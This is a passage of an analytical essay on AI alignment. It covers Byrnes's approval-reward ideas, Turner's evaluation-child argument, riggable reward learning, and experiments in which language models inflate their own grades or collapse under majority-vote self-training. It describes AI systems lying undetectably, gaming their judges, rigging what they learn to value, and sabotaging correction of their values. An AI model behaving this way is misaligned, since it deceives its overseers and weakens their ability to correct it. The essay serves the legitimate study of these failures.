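Even an accurately imagined Hugh might not understand what he is judging. If a machine is inventing a new kind of nanotechnology, the ordinary supervisor it imagines will have no useful opinion about most of its ideas. Byrnes replies that an admired figure can guide someone without supervising his work. A physicist's wish to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character might affect how he conducts himself as a researcher, even though neither could evaluate string theory. Such guidance works for a quality like honesty, which looks much the same in any job, but it works less well if only someone who understands the physics can see the harm in a plan.

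### When nobody could catch the agent

Good conduct may also depend on a small chance of being caught. If so, a machine far more powerful than the people around it might behave well only until it was sure nobody could stop it. Byrnes says he went back and forth on this for a long time, and in the 2026 notes he presents it as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist thinks it is partly true that people generally act to maximise their future prestige. A superintelligent machine with that motive might brainwash people into adoring it. The pessimist's next example is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. He pictures this because it is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligent machine could find lies that nobody could detect, and then it would not picture being caught. The pessimist adds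 that people tend to go wrong when they lack social contact or have unchecked power over others.

Byrnes had earlier compared this kind of shame to the fear of a giant spider in a sealed box. Someone sitting on the box may know that the spider can't get out and still feel anxious, because the situation resembles others that were dangerous. Similarly, a secret misdeed can feel bad because it resembles misdeeds that people discovered. But a feeling based on resemblance may fade as the agent gets used to not being caught.

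The optimist replies that people also care about how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Nobody can trick or brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them, so this desire gives them no reason to seize power over anyone. The optimist also notes that Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is confident that he is right. If he mainly feared disapproval, one would expect the opposite. The optimist concludes that Byrnes is protecting his image of himself as honest and correct.

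That argument is reasonable, but it relies on introspection, and people are often wrong about their own motives in ways that flatter them. The optimist's historical example is also weak. He says that Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years, stayed fairly sane and humble despite his power, but he admits that Lee never had absolute power.

Batson's coin experiments give the pessimist some support, since most of the people who apparently lost the toss in private cheated. But not all of them did, which leaves the question of why some people behave well when they could safely do otherwise.

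The two sides agree that fear of being caught would be a poor safeguard. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive even extreme differences in power, but "it's not automatic". They survive only when the agent comes to its pride in the right way.

He describes two ways such pride can develop. A man called Bob might take pride in knowing about wine because people he admires know about it. Or he might love drinking wine first, come to admire others who love it too, and then take pride in being like them.

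Byrnes thinks that starting from admiration is risky for a machine. Suppose the machine wants Hugh's approval and learns from experience how to get it. Hugh expresses approval every time it succeeds, though the machine may not always have been honest. It will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because how it seems better predicts what Hugh will do next. Byrnes expects the machine to end up with an ordinary hunger for status and a willingness to lie and cheat for it.

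He would rather start from something the machine enjoys for its own sake. An agent that hates confusion and loves understanding might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same. He thinks this is how he became so scrupulous. He admits that the idea may appeal to him partly because the machine would resemble him, and that the mechanism sounds convoluted.

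This would partly answer Dai. An agent that hates confusion has a check from outside its own imagination, because a false theory will eventually make a wrong prediction. It has no such check on whether it treats people well, and someone can love the truth and still lie to others about it. Byrnes would therefore keep a desire for real people's approval in the mixture, even though it tends to encourage flattery, and he doesn't yet know how to balance the two.

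He has no finished plan for building such a machine. His favourite idea so far is an AI system that wants to work out how humanity can survive more powerful AI, and to tell people what it finds even if they won't like it. He writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but the other plans he can think of seem worse to him.

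## How the judge can be corrupted without a plan to corrupt it

Alex has to think of a trick before he can carry it out, and imagined Hugh restrains him by being appalled as soon as he thinks of it. This protects Hugh only from tricks that Alex considers as plans. An inner judge can also gradually become misinformed or lenient through habits and lessons that nobody thinks of as changing the judge, so the judge never gets a chance to object. Anna was thinking about a dinner when she kept the forty pounds, and did not decide to lower her standards.

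### Ways to avoid feeling disapproval

In Byrnes's account, Approval Reward also makes people feel bad when someone they like or admire disapproves of them. He lists five reasons they might not feel bad. They may pay no attention to the critic, or pay attention without triggering what he calls the "social attention reflex", an automatic response to other people on which he thinks the feeling depends. They may see the critic as an enemy or as unimportant, or they may get the impression that the critic is pleased with them.

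Byrnes adds that disapproval gives people a motive to make one or more of the five happen, since each brings relief. Suppose Anna's sister hears about the forty pounds and is appalled. Anna can find relief without wishing that her conscience were more lenient. She can stop answering her sister's calls, or read her messages without picturing her face. She can decide that her sister has always been jealous of her, or that someone who has never worried about rent has no business commenting. If her sister says "Well, it's your decision", Anna can take this as approval.

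Byrnes gives a milder example, in which someone whose friends disapprove of his interests stops mentioning them, perhaps drifts away from those friends, and ends up with new ones who think his interests are cool. He explains the flatterers around powerful people in a similar way. The powerful can choose their company, and their company badly wants to please them, so they can lose their honest critics without dismissing any of them. Byrnes considers himself frank and independent-minded, but says that when he has talked to the few famous people he admires, he has felt an unusually strong pull to impress them.

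The list is about real critics, but it should apply at least as well to imagined ones. An imagined sister appears only when Anna thinks of her, so she is easier to avoid than a real one who can turn up at the door. A man who used to picture his grandmother whenever he was tempted may start to find her old-fashioned and picture her less often, perhaps without ever noticing that he has changed judges.

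Byrnes bases the list on his theory of the brain and everyday observation, and he has not tested it in experiments. Batson's coin experiments give it some support, since participants who cheated seem to have avoided comparing their behavior with their own standard until a mirror made the comparison hard to avoid.

Harshness can weaken the judge as a safeguard, because it makes the judge more unpleasant to think about. Byrnes compares the suffering of others to litter in a park to explain why some people shut it out. A visitor may pick up a single piece, but if he finds a dumpster's worth, he goes and sits somewhere else. Byrnes also suspects that people who have very painful emotions can get into the habit of never examining them. Guilt may work the same way, so Anna might return the money if she felt a little guilty but avoid the subject for years if she felt very guilty.

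### How learning favours a flattering description

Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce this kind of avoidance by itself. In an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes divides a learner into an agent that acts on its desires and a "little demon" that edits them. The demon stands for the learning algorithm. If the agent desires something at 10 points and then gets a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire. But the demon doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean, so it uses rules of thumb, such as crediting or blaming whatever the agent was thinking about when the reward arrived.

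The agent may be thinking about a description of its own conduct. For example, Anna can tell herself "I borrowed some cash from a friend who owes me anyway" or "I took forty pounds of his". Suppose thinking of the flattering description brings her inner judge's mild approval, worth 0.5 points to her, and thinking of the accurate one brings its condemnation, worth −1. At first she thinks of each half the time.

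Let *p* be the share of the time that she uses the flattering description, and let it depend on an adjustable number *θ*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*θ*)).

When *θ* is 0, *p* is one half. Her average reward is 0.5*p* − (1 − *p*), or 1.5*p* − 1. Learning moves *θ* in the direction that raises this average, by an amount proportional to the slope, which is 1.5*p*(1 − *p*). At the start the slope is 0.375, so a step of size 0.5 raises *θ* to 0.1875 and *p*, the flattering share, from 0.50 to about 0.55. After ten steps *p* is about 0.83.

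The judge is as strict at the end as at the beginning and would still condemn the accurate description, but it now hears that description only about one time in six. Scoring plans by the present judge doesn't prevent this, because Anna never makes a plan. The arithmetic also fits the comparison to litter. If the judge had been harsher, scoring the accurate description at −3, the first step would have taken the flattering share to 0.61 instead of 0.55.

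Consequences can counteract this corruption. Suppose that Anna carries on as usual when she uses the flattering description, but loses 5 points if her friend finds out. The flattering description is then worth less than the accurate one if the chance of his finding out is above 30%. But this helps only if learning connects the later penalty to the earlier description. Learning attaches the penalty to whatever is on her mind when it arrives, which may be her friend's habit of counting his money.

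This toy calculation shows only that such a drift can happen. Finding out how much language models inflate their own grades in practice requires experiments.

Byrnes also gives reasons to doubt that an agent would end up caring only about reward. He distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, which is wanting more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, which is wanting nothing else. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak kind. Learning gives credit to food and friendship as well as to the feeling of reward, and whatever gets the credit first tends to keep it. For example, a child learns that sweets are nice. When she later learns that certain brain signals accompany eating them, she doesn't start to crave the signals, because she already expected the pleasure and so has no surprise to learn from.

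An early love of honesty might survive for the same reason, but so might a comfortable excuse. Once Anna has a story that reliably leaves her feeling fine, she is no longer surprised by feeling fine, so she has little reason to learn a different story.

### Plans that the judge overrates

Even a judge that hears the truth makes mistakes, and an agent that wants high ratings has a reason to find them. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument in 2022, partly in an essay with Garrett Baker. He imagines a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well (Turner calls this boy "value-child"), or only about doing what she would rate as working hard and behaving well ("evaluation-child").

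At first they behave alike. But evaluation-child chooses his plans by consulting a model of his mother in his head, and as he gets cleverer he learns more about how it works. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model rates plans slightly higher if they put him near the gym teacher, and he starts to spend more time near the gym teacher. When he is far cleverer, he may discover that if he scrawls certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

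The boy scores every plan by his present model of his mother, and he has neither tampered with that model nor tricked his real mother. Scoring plans this way solves the easy problem of wireheading, but Turner says it doesn't help here. The judge doesn't even have to exist. An agent that wanted the plan Albert Einstein would have rated highest would look for plans that would have fooled Einstein.

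The danger grows with the number of plans the agent considers. Suppose one plan in a thousand fools the judge into giving it an enormous rating. An agent who considers three plans has about a 0.3% chance of finding such a plan, one who considers a thousand has a 63% chance, and one who considers ten thousand is almost certain to find one. If the agent finds one and always picks the plan with the highest rating, he will pick a plan that fools the judge. This is a severe form of what decision theorists call the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the estimate of the highest-rated option to be too high.

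Turner concludes that designers should give up on agents whose main goal is a high rating. He includes Christiano's approval-directed agents if their possible actions are rich enough, such as writing three paragraphs of English. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a judge that can withstand such an agent, and about 90% confident even if the judge is somewhat smarter than the agent.

He would rather build value-child, who also evaluates plans. When his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite before school, value-child predicts that he will daydream through maths, so he makes an excuse and leaves. He does this because he wants to pay attention in class, and he has no separate wish to give himself a good mark for it. Smith similarly distinguished wanting praise from wanting to deserve it, and someone who wants to deserve it gains nothing from a plan that only fools the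 judge.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the mother still has to produce value-child and can make mistakes in doing so. She might get a boy who values challenging work, signs up for harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, if people want a machine to care about diamonds but once mistakenly reward it for putting a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, it may learn to care about pictures. Their errors in judgment then affect the machine during training instead of afterwards.

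Shah also thinks a judge doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't find the judge's errors. A judge who sees all the reasoning behind a plan is harder to fool than one who sees only the plan. For example, if a machine proposes to make a certain strand of DNA and release it in a pond, the judge needs to know what the machine expects the DNA to do.

Shah is right that Turner has moved part of the difficulty to an earlier stage. But evaluation-child still looks for errors, while value-child would avoid them if he knew about them. Turner therefore thinks values can be somewhat imperfect without disaster, much as people love their mothers without having exactly the right kind of love. Shah answers that an agent with slightly wrong values will pursue them with all its intelligence. Who is right probably depends on how wrong the values are, which neither of them has a way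 to measure.

Wei Dai offered a counterexample, saying that most people do not spend their lives trying to maximise some inner rating, yet they often think their way into cults and crazy ideologies. Turner replied that these people had usually met someone who had designed the ideas to win them over. Wei Dai thought many such ideas come from people who are honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner accepted that this made dangerous ideas seem more common than he had assumed.

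Turner describes how value-child could go wrong without any outsider. A person who wants a golden laptop dwells on how the purchase would stimulate the economy and so help people, until his wish to help people also favours the laptop. Turner thinks this is what people usually call motivated reasoning. Anna does something similar when she thinks about the dinner. She wants the money, and she keeps thinking of reasons that will appeal to her sense of fairness.

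Turner expects this to stop once an agent is intelligent enough to negotiate a settlement among its own values. Human experience gives little support for that, since intelligence also helps people think of better excuses.

His argument is strongest against a machine that optimizes only for ratings and searches through an enormous number of plans. It is weaker against an ordinary person, who may consider two or three ways of dealing with a borrowed coat. Its force against an agent that loved its inner judge's approval, but also loved honesty for its own sake, would fall somewhere in between.

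### Choosing a strict or a lenient teacher

An agent that is unsure which standard to apply has to learn it from someone, and it may be able to choose its teacher. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn what to value while already acting on it. Their running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, but the same mathematics applies to a choice of teachers.

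Suppose Maya is training as an accountant and doesn't know how scrupulous she ought to be. She will ask one of two teachers, Mr Lamb or Ms Stone, and adopt the answer as her standard for life. A lenient standard is easy to satisfy, so living by it will earn her 10 points of satisfaction, while living by a strict one will earn her 1. How she can influence her own standard depends on how the teachers answer.

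| How the teachers answer | Chance of a lenient standard if she asks Lamb | Chance if she asks Stone | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb is lenient and Stone is strict | 100% | 0% | riggable |
| Each is equally likely to be lenient or strict, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| They always agree, and are equally likely to be lenient or strict | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |

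If Lamb is lenient and Stone is strict, Maya's choice of teacher determines her standard. If she wants as many points as possible, she will ask Lamb, and she may call this learning even though it teaches her nothing about how scrupulous an accountant should be.

Armstrong and colleagues define these types precisely. Let *h* be the complete history of what the agent does and observes, and let *P*(*R* | *h*) be the probability that the learning process then gives to a reward function *R*. The average reward function after that history is

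*e*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *h*) *R*,

where the sum covers all the reward functions. Learning is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the expected value of *e*(*h*) is the same whatever the agent does. Otherwise it is *riggable*. Learning is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle which reward function is right and the agent only discovers those facts. In symbols,

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *μ*) *P*(*μ* | *h*),

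where the sum covers every possible world *μ*. What the agent does can affect how much it finds out about which world it is in, but not which reward function is right in that world.

When the teachers answer independently, Maya can't make a lenient standard more likely, so she has no reason to prefer either of them for their leniency. But if Lamb would in fact say "lenient" and Stone would say "strict", her standard depends on whom she asks, so no fact about the world settles which standard is right. When the teachers always agree, a fact does settle it, and she can learn it by asking either teacher.

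Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that if the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, and so the same best behaviour.

Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong, as their chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black, and the machine gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the rewards but not the sides, so that it gets the reward for losing. The chance that it will be rewarded for a White win is 50% whether or not it presses the switch, so the learning is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the machine presses the switch.

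Riggable learning can lead an agent to accept a certain loss by every standard it might learn. Suppose that Lamb charges a fee, which lowers Maya's score by 1 point under either standard. She still asks him, because she would score 10 − 1 = 9 by his standard and only 1 by Stone's. Both standards count the fee as a pure loss, but she pays it so that the easier one will be used to judge her. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under unriggable learning never accepts such a loss. They also prove that any riggable process can lead to one if suitable reward functions are substituted and the way the agent learns stays the same.

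The researchers tested the career example in a small computer game. The agent can collect money, worth 10 points if it should be a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point if it should be a doctor. It loses a tenth of a point with each move. The right career is whichever one the mother would name. The researchers compared the ordinary agent with one that always used her answer.

When the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it refused to ask. As long as it hadn't asked, it officially gave each career a probability of one half, so it took the money and credited itself with 4.9 points. By the standard its parents would have given it, it scored −0.1, while the comparison agent scored 0.9. Anna did nearly the same thing with the receipt.

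When the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the agent walked over to ask the mother even though it already knew her answer, because the answer didn't count until it had asked. The detour reduced its score from 9.9 to 9.5. People also ask for advice when they know what the adviser will say, for much the same purpose.

When the parents answered independently, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected an average of 5.2 points but got only 2.45 by the mother's standard. The agent that used the mother's answer got 5.0.

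Scoring plans by the present judge doesn't keep Maya from Lamb, because her present standard is to do whatever her teacher says. If she were sure of her standard, she would have no reason to look for another, but nobody could easily correct her if it was wrong. The robot that avoided the user and kept collecting rocks had the same fault.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes says experts "sloppily talk" as if learning agents always plan to maximise their future reward, and cites this research as an example. He thinks such agents usually want particular things in the world instead. This is a fair objection to treating Maya as if she were calculating points, but she may end up with Lamb without calculating anything. If she leaves his office feeling comfortable and leaves Stone's feeling ashamed, she will probably go back to Lamb, just as Anna goes back to the flattering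 description.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy and illustrate it with an envelope. If people tell a machine to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence what it should value. If they tell it to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. But they can instead tell it to maximise the reward that would have been there in an hour if they had never switched it on. The machine can still put a note in the envelope, but its note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

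People can ask themselves a similar question. Instead of asking whether it is fair to keep the forty pounds, Anna can ask what she would have said last week, when she had nothing to gain, about someone who found money in a borrowed coat. Much of the value of Smith's general rules likewise comes from people forming them before they are tempted. But Anna still has to answer the question today, and she could misremember what she used to think.

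The remedy has a drawback for machines. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify what a machine learns while it is running, the learning will almost certainly be riggable. To prevent this, designers have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. But many designers want to be able to correct a machine later because they don't expect to get such things right the first time.

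### When the judge keeps learning, and when it stops

In Byrnes's dilemma, a machine's judge goes wrong whether it keeps learning or stops. The dilemma applies even when the machine cannot choose its teacher. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls it the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" because it concerns the learning that makes an idea feel good or bad to the machine.

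An invented case shows how the judge can go wrong in both ways. A machine designs products, and its supervisor teaches it that theft is bad. In every example he gives, a thief takes something and the owner no longer has it. He then stops teaching, and a year later the machine works out how to copy a rival company's design files. The rival still has its files, so the copying doesn't resemble any theft the machine has learned about, and the machine doesn't feel that it's bad. The lesson hasn't changed, but it no longer covers everything the supervisor meant by theft.

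Suppose instead that he keeps teaching. The machine shows him an excellent design, and he doesn't know where it came from, so he praises it. The machine then learns that copying a rival's files is good, so it ends up copying in both cases.

Byrnes explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* why more learning may make things worse. Learning fits an agent's desires more closely to its reward function, including the function's errors and odd cases. If human feedback is part of the reward, the closest fit may be an agent that forces people to give it good feedback, an option a crude learner would miss. A reader commented that an agent can be under-sculpted and over-sculpted at once, so the two problems are not simply opposites with a safe point in between. The machine could keep an outdated idea of theft and also learn from its supervisor's mistakes about quality.

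Byrnes sees a related dilemma about values. If designers permanently fix a value such as "torture is bad", they rule out some moral progress and may build a machine that fails when its understanding of the world changes. If they fix nothing, they can't predict what values the machine will have later.

People face this dilemma too. Another comment gives the example of young radicals who tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative. Yet many people are glad of how their values have changed over the decades and think they have grown wiser. Some surely have. But they judge the change by their current values, so they would probably be glad of many changes their younger selves would have dreaded.

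Byrnes leans towards continued learning, as in humans. He hopes the machine could start working on the problem before the most disruptive technologies arrive, which would postpone some of the difficulty. He doesn't think this would postpone all of it, because careful thought about philosophy can change a mind's basic concepts without any new technology. He also thinks a machine could use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it.

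### Whether an agent would guard its own values

A reader of Byrnes's work suggested that Approval Reward works in people partly because they can't edit their minds and other people are hard to fool. Someone who pretends to be a billionaire, for example, usually gets caught. The reader wondered whether a machine might rewrite itself or find clever ways to deceive people. Byrnes replied that he also has strong concerns about this, but no proof that the approach must fail.

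People can't delete their guilt, but they can avoid whoever makes them feel it, repeat a kinder version of events, and spend their time with people who believe that version. These methods change a mind slowly, which offers some protection because friends have months or years to notice. A machine that could edit itself directly might change as much in an afternoon. But its designers could keep a copy of the old judge and compare it with the new one, which nobody can do for Anna.

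Byrnes has argued that a machine would not want to edit itself into a comfortable falsehood. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, he imagines a supervillain who threatens to blow up the moon. Someone who loves the moon would not solve the problem by making himself believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he would judge that idea by what he values now. One response was that "humans fail at this all the time".

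The argument and the response are compatible. Hardly anyone would choose to be deceived about something they love if someone described the deception to them beforehand. But people who deceive themselves seldom get such a description. They avoid a phone call or remember an old grievance, and it doesn't occur to them to consider whether doing so fits their present values.

People also don't object to every change in what they want. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes says he wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. He expects that a machine that understood how its desires change would by default try to sabotage that process, unless it had come to like and endorse it. A machine that protects its values will therefore tend to protect the bad ones too.

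*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* includes a debate between Byrnes's optimist and pessimist about whether foresight would be enough to stop a machine's norms from drifting. The pessimist imagines a machine that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and also wants to respect social norms. It would not drug everyone tomorrow, because the norms forbid it, but it might gradually and unintentionally nudge the norms until they allowed it. The optimist replies that an intelligent machine would notice the pattern and disapprove. The pessimist answers that the drift need not be conscious, and points to human culture, which has drifted with hardly any forethought. The optimist says that culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful machine could plan ahead. The pessimist then accuses him of inconsistency, because he had said that the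 machine's virtues would be safe precisely because they don't aim at future results. The optimist admits that the alignment plan might fail, but thinks that a plan that might work is better than none.

Foresight helps against changes an agent can see coming, but gradual change is hard to catch even for an agent that looks for it. Suppose a machine rates the wrongness of misleading people at 80 out of 100, and each year it rejects any change of more than one point. After 30 years the rating could be 50, without the machine ever having allowed a change it considered serious. If it instead compared each year's rating with the original 80, it would also reject 30 points of real moral progress, and designers would again have to choose between a judge that can drift and one that can't improve.

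Byrnes says in a footnote that he thinks all his proposals, if they work at all, would still work for a machine that can modify itself, but that he hasn't thought about it very carefully. The harder problem may be that an agent predicts how it will change partly from how it describes what it is doing now. If someone had asked Anna, on the evening she threw away the receipt, whether she was becoming a person who keeps other people's money, she would sincerely have said no.

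## Experiments on language models that grade themselves

A direct way to test whether a language model will grade its own work too generously is to use the grade it gives itself as its reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, did this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to classify a film review as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

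In the control condition, the reward was an outside score. For reviews and sums, this was whether the answer was right. For summaries, it was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from using the grade as the reward.

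On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the outside score of its summaries was about 0.05. When the outside score was the reward instead, Llama's summaries scored about 0.20 on it.

Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the model's own grade minus the outside score. On summaries, inflation reached about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't. On film reviews, self-grading models inflated their grades by about 0.20. When grades did not count, inflation on reviews and arithmetic was near zero or negative.

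So more than half of the inflation on summaries appeared without any reward. Some of this may not be overconfidence. A good summary that uses different words from the reference gets a low ROUGE score, so a model that gives a decent summary 0.7 may just be using an ordinary scale. The rise in inflation from 0.55 to 0.92 is safer evidence, because the same scale applies to both figures. But part of that rise may come from worse summaries rather than higher grades. If the summaries in the honest condition scored about 0.20, like those in the control condition, their average grade was about 0.75, compared with 0.97 for the self-grading model. In that case, grades rose by 0.22 and quality fell by 0.15.

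### Why an inflated grade wins

Africa and Ting also prove that an agent in this position does best by inflating. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent can always take an action that controls the measurement and so produces a reward of 1. Honest work earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1. If the agent discounts each later round by a factor *γ*, manipulating the measurement every time is worth

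1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*).

No policy can do better, since no reward is above 1. An agent that works honestly for one round, and then does as well as it possibly can, gets at most

*r* + *γ*/(1 − *γ*).

The first total exceeds the second by 1 − *r*, which is always positive. For example, with *r* = 0.2 and *γ* = 0.9, manipulation is worth 10 and starting with honest work is worth at most 9.2.

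This lemma identifies the best behaviour but does not show that training will produce it, which is why the experiment matters. It also does not imply that the work must get worse. A superb summary and gibberish get the same reward if both are graded 1, so the model has no incentive to write well or badly. Mistral still got 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat doing the task and inflating the grade as two separate sources of reward. But Mistral got no reward for correct sums in this condition, so it may have kept a skill that the training did not disturb.

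The vaguest task produced the most inflation. Africa and Ting guess that this is because honest work on a vague task has a low expected reward, so training favors the certain reward of a high grade sooner. This fits the lemma, because 1 − *r* is large when honest work gets little reward. The measure of inflation also contributes, because no grade can be higher than 1. A model that gets 75% of its sums right can inflate its grades by at most 0.25, while a model whose summaries score 0.05 can inflate them by up to 0.95. Three tasks are too few to separate the effect of vagueness from the effect of low scores.

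Writing down a grade is much cruder than deceiving oneself. Anna can't just declare herself innocent of taking the forty pounds, because she has to convince the observer she imagines, whereas Llama had no such observer. Training made Llama more likely to output high numbers as grades, much as the rats in the 1954 experiment learned to press a lever. The results don't show that Llama came to regard its summaries as good. To deceive itself, an agent of the kind Byrnes describes would have to distort its model of a person it admires, and the experiment doesn't test whether it would.

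*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) comes a little closer. Gemma-3-12B wrote solutions to school maths problems and also judged them, without a list of right answers. The writer could not set the verdict, so it had to produce something the judge would accept. In three of five training runs, the judge's approval rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, but the share of correct answers did not significantly change. The judge approved 54% of wrong answers at the start and between 75% and 82% by the end of those runs. A different model, Qwen3-4B, also approved far more of the wrong answers from two of these runs than it had at the start of training. At least part of the change therefore came from more persuasive answers rather than a more lenient judge. With a different method of verifying answers, this inflation did not appear in any of three runs.

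### Rewarding agreement with oneself

Developers can avoid a practical problem by letting models judge themselves. Training a model to solve maths problems usually requires the right answers, which are expensive to collect and may be unknown for the hardest problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced these answers with a vote. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each problem 32 times. The most common answer counted as right, and every attempt that gave it earned a reward of 1. This is a kind of riggable learning, because the model's behaviour affects which answer counts as right.

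The training worked surprisingly well at first. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate on new competition problems as it had been before training. On two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it achieved 75% of the performance of a model trained on the true answers. It peaked there after 400 to 600 steps, then got much worse while its reward shot up. By the end it was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

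*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an odd example from a smaller model. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a certain strength, the model correctly worked out that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for the speed of a wheel and again answered 0. The reward depended on a vote that counted only final answers. All the model's attempts agreed on 0, so it received the full reward.

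He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the early gains and the later collapse by what they call sharpening. Let *p* be the share of attempts at a problem that give the majority answer. If training fully optimised for the current vote, with a penalty for moving away from the current model, the new share would be

*p*′ = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*),

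where *k* is greater than 1 and is larger when the penalty is weaker. With *k* = 2, a share of 60% rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Real training moves only part of this distance at each step, but in the same direction. Whether the answer is right appears nowhere in the formula. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer to 1 even if that answer is wrong.

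This helps when the model is usually right about the answers it is confident in. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence, its preferred answer changed on only three, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. On the other 22, it just became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

He and colleagues tried five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs, and tuned each one carefully. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable ones failed after about 1,000 training steps. A reward for the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since every extra word lowers that probability. Rewards that averaged confidence over the words led to repetition, because a model's confidence can be very high when it repeats itself.

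### Why the collapse needs many problems

Whether training collapses depends heavily on the number of problems. When He and colleagues trained a model for 600 steps on each of several problem sets, it stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The model also improved on new problems after training on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. Shafayat and colleagues similarly saw no fall in accuracy when they trained on an exam with only 30 problems.

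*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. A model can become surer of a separate answer to each problem, or it can develop a habit that affects every problem, such as a preference for the answer 0. Each of *N* problems gets only 1/*N* of the training, so the separate answers become firm slowly when *N* is large. The habit gets reward from all the problems, so its growth rate doesn't depend on *N*. Once an answer is firm, the habit can no longer easily change it. With few problems, the answers become firm before the habit is strong enough to matter, but with many problems, the habit becomes strong enough to change the answers before they are firm.

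In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins when the number of problems exceeds roughly

ln(1/*δ*) / (*λ*²*G*).

Here *δ* is the size of the accidental bias that starts the habit, *λ* measures how strongly the habit affects each answer, and *G* is larger when the model is less sure of its answers at the start. Halving *λ* makes the threshold about four times as high. In a small network, removing the shared direction that carried the habit prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory ranked the network's training runs by risk, but it predicted which ones would collapse no more accurately than assuming that all of them would.

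People may have a version of this problem. Anna's story about the unpaid dinner excuses her only for taking money from one friend, but "everyone does it" would excuse her for almost anything. If relief reinforces whichever excuse produced it, the general excuse will be reinforced far more often.

### Random mistakes and mistakes that lean one way

An inner judge can be careless without being biased, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) show why the difference matters in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They compared the change that training would make to a model under faulty rewards with the change it would make under correct ones. Their measure of agreement is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they conflict.

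Reversing 20% of the rewards at random gave a measure of 1.01, which is within the margin of error of 1. The measure fell to 0.29 when a rule reversed the same share by marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right. When the rule reversed 31% of the rewards, the measure was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly the wrong way.

Random errors on different problems mostly cancel, but errors that follow a rule add up, like those of onlookers at a quarrel who all belong to one party. A self-flattering judge's errors add up because they are always in its own favour. Such a judge could therefore do more harm than one that makes many more mistakes at random, though Wilson and colleagues did not test a self-flattering judge.

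They found that the errors of majority voting were close to random, which explains the early gains but seems hard to reconcile with the later collapse. However, they followed training closely for only 20 steps. Over nine of those steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than random ones would, and in Ding's theory a small shared bias is enough to start a collapse. Even in this short period, training with true answers worked better. On a test of 500 problems, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true answers.

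### Whether models favour their own work

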